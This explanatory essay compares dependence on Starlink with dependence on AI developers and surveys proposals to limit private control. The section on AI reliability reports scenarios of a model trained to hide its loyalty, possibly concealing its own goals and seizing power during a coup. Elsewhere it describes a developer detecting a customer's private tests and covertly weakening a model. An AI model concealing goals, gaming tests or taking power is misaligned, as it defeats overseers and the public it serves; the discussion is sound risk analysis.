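The secret build-up is the most speculative, because it needs factories that run almost without people and a government that does not notice them. Gradual takeover has the most precedent. Davidson cites Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but came to be widely considered authoritarian after its leaders packed the courts and legislature with loyalists. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce existing laws selectively against opponents, which today takes many officials. Governments might also get most of their revenue by taxing AI companies.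 Leaders would then have less reason to keep citizens prosperous, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil or minerals.

### Presidents and chief executives

Forethought names company leaders, heads of state and military officials, without ranking them, as the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. Davidson said in the interview that a company's leaders have the strongest models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene in the company to get exclusive use of them. But a president can act openly, by claiming that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks current American law might allow this, although it would contradict the constitution's purpose of limiting a president's control over the army.

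A company would have to keep its plan secret for years, and in that time someone might run a better test on an old copy of the model, or an employee might look through the training records. By this comparison, a president who already commands an army faces fewer technical obstacles than a chief executive. Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers face few checks.

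When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He reached it roughly by supposing that the plan had two uncertain steps, each with about a 40 per cent chance, which gives 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a president or a company might try. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the risk, but no data support it.

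### Concentration of power without a coup

Hadshar has since described a slower process in which nobody has to overthrow a government. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that elections, courts and newspapers could survive while a small group made the important decisions. Today people have bargaining power partly because others need their work, so they can strike, resign or refuse. If AI could do all economically valuable work, most people would lose this power.

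Wealth would also become easier to turn into power. Today, a billionaire who wants a large project done has to find skilled people willing to do it, and very large organisations are hard to coordinate. With AI, he could pay for more computing power to run more copies of a system, then spend any profits on more AI labour. A shortage of chips would slow this expansion, but Hadshar expects it to be much faster than hiring and training people.

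People might not understand what was happening in time to resist. Hadshar expects events and information to move so fast that journalists and court staff will need AI to decide what deserves their attention. The companies supplying the AI could then influence what these workers notice. Qureshi objected that people would distrust an AI's answers about its powerful owners. Hadshar agreed that users might abandon obviously biased systems, but worried about systems that were only slightly biased and too useful to give up.

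Qureshi also doubted that voters would surrender rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar doesn't expect them to lose the vote. In her scenario, biased AI helps parties choose candidates the big technology companies like, and those candidates compete to offer generous payments to people without jobs. Voters get richer and are content, while a few owners decide foreign policy and investment.

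This scenario requires AI to replace nearly all human work, a very large assumption, though it requires no secret army. Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about the kind of corporate influence already seen in history. Musk's control of Starlink is an example of such influence. It gave him power over particular military operations, but SpaceX still depended on employees, customers and governments.

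### Whether governments could stop it

One objection to the idea that an AI company could seize power is that, unlike governments, AI companies have no armies, police or courts. The events of 2026 mostly support this objection. The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from its customers within hours, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its contracts. If a chief executive were preparing a coup, the government could seize his offices and arrest him.

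The government's power to restrain companies is a good reason to doubt that a company could suddenly take over, but it does not help if the person seizing power already runs the government. The ability to order Anthropic to withdraw a model would then be part of the danger, since a president could use similar pressure to obtain models for himself and deny them to opponents. A company could also gain influence over a government gradually, as in Hadshar's scenario, until officials no longer wanted to restrain it. American courts did limit Trump's measures against Anthropic in 2026, but judges need officials to carry out their orders, and Forethought is concerned that those officials could be AI systems loyal to the president.

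### Whether AI is reliable enough

Current AI models still make mistakes that would ruin a plot. Amodei argued during the dispute with the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. Davidson expects strategic planning to improve later than coding or mathematics, because nobody can test a political plan as quickly as a computer can check a program. Forethought's researchers agree that today's systems could not do what they describe, so the objection is mainly about when the danger might arrive. An army at war might also adopt AI weapons before they were reliable.

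The plotters should also worry about unreliable AI. Filan, the AXRP host, pointed out that a leader who had trained a model to hide its loyalty would have reason to fear that it was also hiding its own goals. Davidson replied that the company could keep its best tests secret from the model and use them to check it, but he accepted that a leader worried about this would hesitate to deploy the model throughout an army. In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argued that a coup would make it easy for such a model to take power itself, because most people would oppose the coup and the plotters would have few humans to supervise the AI.

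### Whether one developer could keep a lead

A company can have exclusive access only while its rivals are behind. The gap of about four months between open-weight models and the best closed ones leaves little time to use an advantage over a whole country. Forethought replies that the leader could pull away once AI did most AI research, because each better model would speed up work on the next. If research became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

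AI developers reported rapid progress towards this in 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI wrote the same month in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

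Both companies assessed themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. People still supervised Claude's work and set OpenAI's research priorities. Over half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting studies.

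Two case studies are too few to show what AI can do across a whole company, but they suggest that AI automates engineering more easily than scientific judgement. Faster research had also not produced a clear jump in overall progress. Epoch AI found in September that the best score on its index of model capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Even if the companies' figures are right, they do not show that one developer is widening its lead over the others. OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating research, so each can use AI to keep up with the other. For a lasting lead, one of them would have to automate research well before the other, or have much more computing power for its AI researchers. Forethought adds that a leader could also lobby for restrictions on its rivals, or a government could merge the projects. No developer is known to have had such a lead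 by autumn 2026.

### What restricted releases change

Forethought predicted in 2025 that developers would probably keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra were early examples. People disagree about how such limits affect the risk of a coup. A model that finds software flaws could help a small group disrupt a government's communications at a critical moment, so keeping it from the public makes such an attack harder. But anyone planning a coup would then have reason to pressure or infiltrate the company that controls access.

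Forethought's approach to cyber capabilities partly resembles Project Glasswing because it would give access first to those who protect critical systems and widen it later. It would also have several independent parties monitor all use, including the developer's. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with dozens of organisations, which is very different from one person having sole use of a superior model for years. But the number of outside users does not show who inside Anthropic could use the model without safeguards, or whether anyone independent would have noticed if they misused it.

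## Where the comparison between satellites and AI holds and where it fails

Customers subscribe to both satellite internet and most leading AI models as services that the provider can change or stop remotely. The two services differ in how quickly a customer can replace the provider and how much the provider knows about what the customer is doing. The table compares them as they stood in late 2026. AI has two columns because a customer who runs an open-weight model on its own computers is in a very different position from one who uses a model on the developer's servers.

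| Feature | Starlink and Starshield | AI model on the developer's servers | AI model the customer runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | One at full scale, and a much smaller European network | Several, mostly American | Several, including Chinese developers |
| Time to replace | Years for an army | Days for simple tasks, months for complex ones | None while the copy still does the job |
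| Can the user see a restriction? | Usually, because the link drops or slows | A refusal is visible, but a fall in quality may not be | The developer cannot add one to an existing copy |
| Can the user hold a copy? | No | No | Yes, with enough chips |
| Does the provider see the content of use? | It sees location and traffic volume, but not what the user has encrypted | Normally yes | No |
| How far does one person decide? | Musk controls the company's votes | It varies by company | The user decides |
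| What can the home government do? | Pay, press or order the operator | Order the developer to withdraw a model, or perhaps to supply one | Restrict new versions and chips, but hardly reach existing copies |

### Suppliers and substitutes

A replacement for Starlink has to be in orbit before anyone can use it. OneWeb is the nearest substitute, but its owner, Eutelsat, has sold all its available capacity in Ukraine, according to Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink*. The European Union's planned constellation, IRIS², will not begin launching until 2029. Officials in Kyiv expect progress on a European alternative within five years. By contrast, a rival AI model is usually already running, and customers can reach it with the computers they have. However, the rival might lack the chips to serve a very large customer.

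AI also has more suppliers. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (Baldoni and Di Luna, 2025) lists the main providers of several technologies by region. For satellite constellations, it names two American companies and one European, with Chinese networks still in development. For AI, it names six American companies, five Chinese and four European. The AI list overstates the alternatives, because it includes companies such as Siemens and Nokia that could not supply a replacement for a leading general-purpose model. The political scientist Henry Farrell also wrote, in Programmable Mutter's *What would Muskism be without Musk?*, that other countries have few alternatives to Starlink but may be able to find substitutes for Musk's AI.

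Having several suppliers protects a foreign customer less if they all answer to the same government. Baldoni and Di Luna treat trust in a supplier as dependent on the customer's country, so they class Microsoft as trusted for the United States but untrusted for China.

### What the provider can see and control

SpaceX doesn't need to read the data it carries for customers, who can encrypt their messages. Baldoni and Di Luna argue that encryption and secure hardware can protect secrets from an untrusted provider, but that the risk that the provider stops providing the service is harder to reduce. With hosted AI, secrecy is difficult too, because ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to the server but not while the model processes it, so the developer can normally read it.

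An AI developer can see what a customer requests, so it can restrict use more precisely than a satellite operator can with a speed cap. The developer can help a customer repair software and refuse to help it break into someone else's. This blocks fewer harmless uses, but it also means that the developer judges the customer's purpose in each request and may learn the customer's secrets.

A military that has its own copy of an AI model is protected if the developer later changes its mind, but it cannot keep a copy of a satellite constellation. The Claude models already delivered to the Pentagon gave it part of this protection, though Anthropic could still refuse to supply the next version.

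Musk has unusually complete control of SpaceX. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* cites Reuters' sources as saying that staff complied with his reported order to cut service around Kherson, although it shocked some of them. AI developers vary in how much control one person has. Customers of Musk's own AI models depend on him, as Starlink's customers do. At OpenAI, the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

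The comparison holds best for the home government's power over the company. SpaceX has changed Starlink service at Washington's request, and Anthropic withheld Fable 5 from foreigners on the government's orders.

### A worked example of exposure

A user's exposure to a provider is the daily loss without the service multiplied by the number of days needed to replace it. Suppose a ministry relies on a satellite network for its border patrols and on an AI model to analyse intelligence reports. The figures below are invented and assume that losing either service costs the ministry $1 million a day.

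| Invented case | Loss per day | Days to replace | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite network, with a substitute four years away | $1 million | 1,460 | $1.46 billion |
| AI model built deeply into the ministry's systems | $1 million | 210 | $210 million |
| AI model with an equally good rival on the market | $1 million | 60 | $60 million |
| AI model with a tested backup already installed | $1 million | 3 | $3 million |

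In this example, if replacing the AI model takes 60 days, losing it would have to cost about 24 times as much per day as losing the satellites for the ministry to be equally exposed. The last row also shows how much a user can gain by preparing. The ministry can install a second AI model this month, whereas it cannot get its rival satellite network much sooner.

Exposure is the loss if the provider never restores the service, so it is usually larger than the actual loss. The speed cap of October 2026 lasted about ten days, which would have cost the hypothetical ministry $10 million. Exposure still matters in negotiations, because a ministry facing a loss of $1.46 billion might accept demands that it would reject if it could replace the provider in two months.

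The formula assumes that the loss is the same every day and ends all at once, but a user may recover part of the service early. Ukrainian units, for example, could move some traffic to other networks while their fastest drones stayed on the ground. Money is also a poor measure of military losses, though a commander could do the same calculation with missed interceptions.

### If one developer's lead becomes lasting

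The 60-day figure depends on a rival having an equally good model. Suppose the best available substitute is weaker, and the ministry still loses $400,000 a day after installing it. That loss continues until a rival catches up and the ministry spends another 60 days installing the better model.

If rivals catch up in four months, which is roughly how far open-weight models have lagged recently, the ministry loses $60 million in the first 60 days and $48 million over the next 120, for a total of $108 million. If they take three years, the second amount rises to $438 million and the total to $498 million, and if they never catch up, the losses continue indefinitely.

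Even $400,000 a day may be too low when the ministry faces an opponent. A slightly weaker model can still translate documents well, but it may be of little use for defending a network against attackers who have the stronger one. If the substitute were worth nothing, a three-year lead would make the exposure about $1.16 billion, close to the satellite case. The argument that AI could help someone seize power also relies partly on such a lead. The present difference between satellites and AI therefore depends on continued competition, and nothing about the technology guarantees that competition will continue.

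### A model that gets worse without notice

The exposure formula applies only once the user loses the service, so it doesn't cover a provider that keeps the service running but makes it worse. A developer could send a customer's requests to a cheaper model, or train a model to give weak answers on certain subjects. The customer would keep paying for the answers and acting on them.

If a hidden restriction costs the invented ministry only $200,000 a day, but the ministry takes 400 days to notice it and 60 more to move to a rival, the total loss is $92 million. That is more than the $60 million it would have lost if the developer had openly shut the model off. The loss from a hidden restriction is therefore the daily loss multiplied by the total number of days needed to notice the restriction and replace the model.

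Satellite users notice restrictions sooner than AI users do. In October, Ukrainian forces saw their connections fail and contacted SpaceX's customer support, which told them that Starshield would be restricted at 100 miles per hour and above. Financial Express' *Elon Musk defends Starlink restrictions in Ukraine* attributes this account to an anonymous source cited by Fox News Digital. If the account is accurate, it also counts against the White House's explanation that the slowdown was a technical malfunction. In November, Ukraine could again measure the effect, although SpaceX denied causing it.

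With a hosted AI model, the user may be unable to establish even the effect. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a ministry that asks for an analysis usually has no correct one to compare it with. The ministry can repeat a private set of test questions every week, but a developer that reads the requests might recognise the test and answer it better than ordinary requests.

An open refusal does less harm than a hidden weakness because the customer knows that it needs another tool, as when GPT-6 Astra refuses an advanced cyber request. Holding a copy of the model also helps, because a copy that passed its tests in January is the same model in June. But a copy doesn't protect the customer from a weakness that the developer built in before delivery, which the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

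### Whether "state-like power" is the right description

Some scholars think the owners of such systems hold power that resembles a government's. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of essays published by Cambridge University Press, discusses this claim from several sides. Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces the forum, argues that technology founders want to govern others without outside interference. She compares them with "company-states" such as the East India Company, an English trading firm founded in 1600. The company came to rule much of India, with its own taxes and army, until the British government took over in 1858.

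Atal acknowledges that the colonial companies had armies, while today's founders use the state to enforce their claims. SpaceX also collects no taxes from Ukrainians and cannot punish them. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, offers a closer historical parallel in *How Elon Musk Could Turn National Governments Into Potemkin Powers*. He recalls that Indian princes argued over the size of their gun salutes while British engineers laid the telegraph wires that made the princes dependent. British operators could delay or even change messages. He says the owners of today's networks are gaining "sovereign power without sovereign responsibility".

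Alina Utrata's essay in the Cambridge forum explains that while a company that lobbies has to persuade an official, one that runs a state's computer systems can turn them off. She states with more certainty than the evidence supports that Musk did this in 2022 to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But her argument depends only on the ability to cut service, which SpaceX plainly has. It also applies to cloud computing, where Amazon claimed in 2020 to serve more than 6,000 government agencies.

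The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff call governments' reliance on SpaceX "sovereignty as a service". In Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), they say that SpaceX wants governments to be strong enough to act but to need SpaceX to do it. They borrow the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's distinction between territorial sovereignty, which is legal authority over a country, and functional sovereignty, which is the practical ability to carry out decisions. Ukraine has the authority to order a drone strike, for example, but needs a working communications link to carry it out. Tarnoff told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that countries buy these systems to become more self-reliant but end up more dependent.

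The comparison with satellites fits AI when a government rents a model and builds its work around it, but less well when the government can change models in two months or keep its own copy.

The term "state-like" fits some of these decisions, such as Musk's refusal near Sevastopol, better than it fits the companies, because a company that withholds a tool from an army does not command that army. Mint reports that the Kherson shutdown stalled the encirclement of Russian troops at Beryslav, and that Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson. If the report is right, one executive's order helped defeat an operation but did not decide the campaign.

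Project Glasswing comes closer to state-like power than Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did. Anthropic chose which organisations would be first to defend themselves with a tool that nobody else sold, much as a government might ration protection in an emergency. But the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and hire its competitors.

The word also draws attention to accountability, which Erin Lockwood examines in the same forum. Voters can remove a president, but shareholders mostly supervise a founder's financial decisions. She quotes a Pentagon official who said of the 2022 dispute, "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract or something."

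### Networks as weapons of the state

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Underground Empire* (2023) that the United States turned private networks for payments, data and technology into weapons. Such networks tend to run through a few central points. A government with legal power over one of those points can watch what passes through it and cut off an enemy's access.

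This account fits both satellites and AI models. Access to either can be cut off, as the terminals linked to Hezbollah and the order on Fable 5 showed. Surveillance is easier with a hosted AI model because the developer can read the customer's queries. A foreign ministry that uses an American model therefore has to consider American surveillance as well as a cutoff.

Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler make a related argument in the Cambridge forum that rivalry with China has turned technology companies into national assets that have to serve their government's strategy. As evidence, they say Musk threatened to restrict Starlink in Ukraine unless Kyiv agreed to a minerals deal. Reuters instead attributed the alleged threat to American negotiators, which would better support Taggart and Schindler's main argument.

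Both accounts can be true, because a company may act for its government one month and for its owner the next. Private control also lets officials avoid responsibility, as Jill Goldenziel points out in a Forbes column. When reporters asked Trump who had ordered the October restrictions, he answered, "I wouldn't tell you if I did know," according to WKYU's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026).

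### The defence of private discretion

Musk's defenders regard his control of Starlink as ordinary ownership. Amuse on X's *Elon Musk's Starlink Doesn't Threaten Sovereignty in Orbit*, from a newsletter that supports him, argues that SpaceX is not a public utility and that Musk took nothing from governments but built a network they had failed to build, which now serves villages, hospitals and armies. On this view, whoever creates a service may decide whom to serve, and a government that dislikes the terms should build its own. Musk makes a similar case when he says SpaceX has done more to defend Ukraine than any other private company.

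This is a good answer to the claim that SpaceX owed Ukraine a connection in February 2022, but it is weaker once others have paid for the service and come to rely on it. Goldenziel writes that by the autumn of 2022 the United States, Poland and other countries were covering about 85 per cent of the cost of Ukraine's terminals and 30 per cent of the cost of connecting them. SpaceX was therefore still bearing much of the cost. But by October 2026 Ukraine was using Starshield under arrangements that ran until May 2027. An owner who has sold a service for a fixed period has given up some freedom to withdraw it, though how much depends on the contract.

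Amuse on X also expects the problem to fade, with Starlink's share of active satellites falling to between 24 and 50 per cent by 2030 and below 20 per cent by 2050. The forecast assumes about 100,000 satellites worldwide in 2050, but the FCC has since licensed SpaceX alone for up to a million orbital data centres. In the Cambridge forum, Daniel Drezner offers better evidence that corporate dominance often fades. None of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still among the ten largest in 2025, while the list of the ten largest economies had changed by only a fifth. Such change can take decades, however, which is too long for an army at war to wait.

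Defenders can add that contractors have always influenced the governments they supply. Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) acknowledges that traditional arms makers lobby hard for their share of the budget. But Sharon Weinberger, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told the magazine that nobody has to ask Lockheed Martin's chief executive for permission to use its jets against Iran. Her objection applies more to SpaceX than to Anthropic, which could not interrupt a mission. Newsweek does not object to a company setting limits if both sides agree on them before the military starts using the technology.

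Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, objects in *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* (2026) that customers cannot contest a private decision as they can a political one. He points out that Zelensky spent years building relationships with presidents and members of Congress, but the Trump administration then said it did not control the company. Those relationships may still have helped to end the speed limit, but Kyiv could not know in advance whether they would.

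The most important argument for private discretion is that a company's refusal can stop a government from abusing its power. Utrata worries about corporate control but takes this possibility seriously, and mentions Google employees who protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI programme. She also cites the political theorist David Ciepley, who has found that medieval towns and guilds often brought elections and other republican practices into monarchies. He argues that modern companies, by contrast, are mostly authoritarian bodies inside democracies. On this reasoning, a company's refusal deserves more trust if its members or the public have some say in how it is run.

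Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans is the clearest recent example of a company acting as a check on government, if one accepts its view of the danger. The refusal kept Anthropic from taking part, but the Pentagon could still turn to other developers. A single company's refusal restrains a government only if the government cannot quickly replace the company, and a company that hard to replace could also obstruct a legitimate operation. Several independent developers could restrain a government by all refusing the same abuse, while no single developer could stop the government's lawful work.

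## Proposals for limiting private control

After the October 2026 speed limit, American politicians and commentators proposed several ways to end Musk's control over such decisions. Some want the US government to own SpaceX, while others would bind the company by contract or regulation. Foreign governments are paying for their own networks, and AI developers face similar proposals. Most of these measures would restrain a company's owner, but fewer would help a user whose service the US government wanted to restrict.

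### Public ownership

Robert Reich, secretary of labor under President Clinton, said in October that Democrats should prepare to nationalise SpaceX and Starlink and run them as a public corporation. He argued that no private person should have such power, least of all one who depends on government contracts, according to Blaze Media's *'Defund Musk': Robert Reich calls for government takeover of SpaceX and Starlink* (2026). Musk replied that "stealing companies is a serious crime".

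Jonathan Last, executive editor of the anti-Trump conservative publication The Bulwark, titled an essay "Nationalize SpaceX", but used the word as shorthand for several options, including breaking the company up or regulating it aggressively (extracts in Twitchy's *The Bulwark*, 2026). Last wrote that even a wise and benevolent owner would be an unacceptable risk if he controlled SpaceX outright. In *SpaceX Is a De Facto Government Agency. It Should Be Nationalized*, Meyerson (2026) blames the government for contracting out work it used to do itself.

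Keith explains that the government could buy all of SpaceX, buy a controlling stake or set up a public corporation. Buying the whole company would be extremely expensive, because the Constitution requires fair compensation and SpaceX was valued at about $1.7 trillion when it listed its shares in June, according to The Nation's *Today a Welfare Trillionaire Is Born*. A controlling stake would be hard to get without Musk's agreement, because he holds most of the votes.

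Taking over Starlink alone would cost less than taking over all of SpaceX. It would also avoid Surber's objection, in *The attack on SpaceX*, that taking over SpaceX would raise free speech problems because the company owns X. But a public Starlink would still need SpaceX's satellites and rockets, so Musk would keep some influence over it as a supplier.

Temporarily seizing a company costs even less. An essay excerpted in Drudge Retort's *It's Time to Take Starlink Away from Elon Musk* cites Montgomery Ward, a retailer that also made tractors and car parts. In April 1944, its chairman refused to comply with wartime labour agreements, and President Roosevelt sent troops to take over its Chicago plant. The troops carried the chairman out of his office, but the government never meant to keep the company.

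In October 2022, David Frum, a former speechwriter for President George W. Bush, suggested having a plan ready to nationalise Starlink quickly, with compensation, if Musk cut off Ukraine for political reasons. Miltimore (2022) replied in *Former Bush Speechwriter Says Feds Should Plan to Seize Starlink* that American governments had used wartime emergencies to justify some of their worst violations of civil liberties. Among his examples was President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman lacked the authority to seize them, so a president who seized Starlink would need a clear basis in law.

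Public ownership would probably have prevented the reported Kherson shutdown of 2022, since the Biden administration was arming the Ukrainian offensive that the shutdown disrupted. It might not have changed the refusal near Sevastopol, because Biden also feared escalation. In October 2026, public ownership would have stopped Musk if he acted alone. But if the order came from the White House, as Reuters' sources said, public ownership would have made it easier for the president's staff to slow the network.

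Supporters of nationalisation have not always allowed for this. The economist Paul Krugman called for nationalisation again when the speed limit returned in November. In the same post, *Elon Still Loves Vladimir*, he speculated that Trump officials sympathetic to Putin might have asked Musk for the restriction. If so, nationalisation would have put the network under the administration those officials served.

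A president could also use the threat of nationalisation to punish an owner. During Trump's feud with Musk in June 2025, the strategist Steve Bannon urged Trump to take over SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. The American Prospect's *Steve Bannon Is Right About Elon Musk* (2025) supported the idea, but its account of how Putin crushed Russian businessmen who had displeased him illustrates this danger.

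A public corporation could have directors with fixed terms and a charter that barred the president from restricting service without telling Congress. This would answer part of the objection, though Ukraine would still depend on a foreign legislature to defend its access. In *Don't Nationalize SpaceX*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein says he thinks government control would do much more harm than ordinary regulation.

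Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a levy, paid in shares, that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI developers. An independent commission would manage the holdings. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) goes further, but only if the companies fail financially. It proposes turning their research side into national laboratories that answer to Congress and running their data centres like local water or electricity utilities. Such a failure looked unlikely after Anthropic's share sale in November.

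If Anthropic had been a federal agency in February 2026, it could hardly have refused Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude. Schneier and Sanders want to align AI with democratic values, but under federal ownership the limits on surveillance would have depended on the administration that wanted them removed. Splitting ownership between Congress's laboratories and local utilities might preserve some ability to refuse such demands.

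### Contract terms

A government could leave SpaceX in private hands and buy its services on stricter terms. *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Masoud, 2026) recommends this approach for defence purchases generally, so that the United States buys in a way that "preserves leverage after the contract is signed".

For a service like Starshield, the contract could work as follows:

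- **Notice:** SpaceX tells the Pentagon and the army using the service before it changes speed, coverage or the service plan.
- **A named decision-maker:** One official has to approve each restriction in writing, and the contract says who that is.
- **Logs:** SpaceX records who requested, approved and carried out each change, and gives the customer a copy.
- **Penalties:** SpaceX pays if it restricts the service without approval.

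Members of Congress are asking for much of this information after the restriction was imposed. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), senior Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, asked Hegseth on 19 October who had authorised it, under what authority, why and for how long. With these terms in place, the Pentagon could have answered from its own files. Shaheen and Tillis want safeguards so that the restriction "never happens again", according to Anews' *US senators demand restoration of Ukraines Starshield capabilities* (2026).

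Congress could require such terms by law. Lynn (2026), in *Rep. Levin Says "an Unelected Billionaire" Shouldn't Control U.S. Foreign Policy*, reports that Representative Mike Levin wants to use the annual defence policy and spending bills to rein in SpaceX. Senator Richard Blumenthal has called for "public interest controls" on Starlink and Starshield, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026). Fakti.bg reports that the House members who wrote to Hegseth on 22 October wanted Ukraine's service to have no speed limits and to cover Russian territory. Coverage over Russia would be harder to secure, because it would involve the United States more directly in Ukrainian strikes there.

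These terms would have made the most difference in October 2026. Ukrainian commanders would have known about the cap before their drones lost contact, and the logs would have recorded whether SpaceX had received an instruction. The terms would not have helped near Sevastopol in 2022, because no contract covered the service that Ukraine wanted.

The penalty would have to be large. Poland pays about $50 million a year for Starlink service in Ukraine, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. A ten-day refund would have cost SpaceX about $1.4 million, a trivial amount for a company of its size. The loss of future contracts, which Himes has threatened, would be a stronger deterrent.

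SpaceX could object that a notice period would protect an enemy who had captured a terminal. The contract could allow an immediate cutoff in such cases, as long as SpaceX explained the cutoff within a day and restored any terminal it had blocked by mistake. SpaceX might also charge more to accept these limits. The Pentagon would have to decide whether a reliable service was worth the extra money, as it does with other military equipment.

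A bigger weakness is that the US government is the customer, so the Pentagon would not have penalised SpaceX for the slowdown if the White House had ordered it. Ukraine would therefore need its own right to receive the notices and logs, and Congress should get copies automatically. The president could still order a restriction, but would find it harder to deny doing so.

AI contracts need similar terms, and should also cover changes that a user might not notice. A developer could promise to announce every new version and keep the old one running while customers test the replacement. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which shows that a long warning is commercially possible. But no contract could have given customers notice before Claude Fable 5 went offline, because the Commerce Department's order took effect immediately.

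### A duty to serve on equal terms

In *Too Big to Nationalize*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) bases his case for nationalising SpaceX on *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 Supreme Court ruling. The court let Illinois regulate Chicago's privately owned grain elevators, on which the region's farmers depended. It reasoned that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the whole community. But the elevators stayed in private hands, so the ruling is a better precedent for regulating SpaceX than for taking it over.

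A law could extend the common-carrier duties of American telephone companies to satellite operators. Under such a law, SpaceX would have needed a regulator's approval before it cut working service around Kherson. In October 2026 it would have had to justify a speed limit on Ukraine's terminals if other Starshield customers had none. The law would have to cover foreign military users explicitly, and American sanctions could still override it in places such as Crimea.

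The regulator might not be willing to enforce the duty. In April 2024 a Ukrainian-American organisation asked the FCC to hold a hearing on whether Musk was fit to keep SpaceX's licences. Keith reports that Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner and now its chairman, dismissed the request as "regulatory harassment". A user would therefore need the right to go to a court that could act within days.

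The duty of equal service is harder to apply to AI because a model does part of the customer's work. A telephone company can connect two criminals without helping them plan a crime, but a model that accepts every request might find the security flaw they need to break into a bank. If Anthropic had owed everyone equal service in April 2026, it would have had to sell Mythos Preview to attackers and defenders at the same time.

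The duty would need an exception for safety, which a developer could abuse by describing a commercial refusal as a safety measure. Regulation could address this by governing how the developer decides, while leaving it free to refuse dangerous uses. The developer would have to publish its criteria, give written reasons for each refusal and admit any applicant as qualified as those it had already admitted. An outside reviewer could overturn a decision, and each refusal would lapse after a fixed time unless the developer justified it again.

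Under such a rule, a bank left out of Project Glasswing could have asked why JPMorganChase was admitted. Anthropic's tiers of access already resemble the first part of this system, but the company judges its own decisions. The reviewer would have to work quickly, because a place in the programme is worth much less once other models are as capable.

A duty to offer equal terms would not have helped the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, because it would have entitled the Pentagon only to the same product as similar customers. Anthropic did not offer any customer a version of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing.

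### More suppliers and independent systems

The European Union's main answer to Starlink is IRIS², a network for secure government communications. In August 2026 the European Commission agreed with an industrial consortium to expand the plan from 282 satellites to 348, 330 of them in low orbit. The first launches are due in 2029. Bonora and colleagues put the cost of an earlier, smaller design at about €10.5 billion, including €6.5 billion of public money. Poland is adding €656 million, and Spain plans to invest between €1.6 billion and €2 billion.

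Starlink would still be much bigger. In Bonora and colleagues' simulation of the earlier design, Starlink had about 4.5 times as much total capacity in each area, but only about 1.4 times as much per user when both networks served the same number of people. With 2,500 to 10,000 users in an area, each IRIS² user got 20 to 60 megabits per second, similar to a mobile phone connection. This suggests that a few hundred satellites could serve governments adequately. For Ukraine, which needs a substitute now, IRIS²'s launch date is a bigger problem than its capacity.

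Several other networks could help sooner:

- **OneWeb**, the European network, already works, but its owner has sold all its capacity in Ukraine.
- **Telesat Lightspeed**, a Canadian network of 225 satellites, aims to offer global service in early 2028. Canada has committed about C$1.44 billion in loans and equity, and signed a separate defence contract for C$2.3 billion.
- **ICEYE and Nokia**, both Finnish, plan to build systems that governments would own and control. They expect to launch their first communications satellites in 2028, and Ukraine's defence ministry is reportedly involved.
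- **Amazon Leo** is still deploying its satellites. As an American company, Amazon could protect a customer from Musk but not from an order by the US government.

Taiwan has committed $1.3 billion to its own network. Some governments have also cut back on Starlink. The Canadian province of Ontario, for example, cancelled a $100 million contract.

New networks may need SpaceX to launch them. The company carries out 94 per cent of launches from the United States, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). Telesat has booked 14 of its rockets. SpaceX could delay a rival by changing its launch schedule, but it could not control the rival's satellites once they were in orbit.

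With spare capacity on another network, some Ukrainian units could have switched when Starshield slowed down in October 2026, provided their drones had compatible terminals or there was enough time to fit them. A European network would make Ukraine dependent on European governments instead, which Kyiv may prefer. Ukraine would be independent only if it controlled its own satellites, which would be expensive for a country at war.

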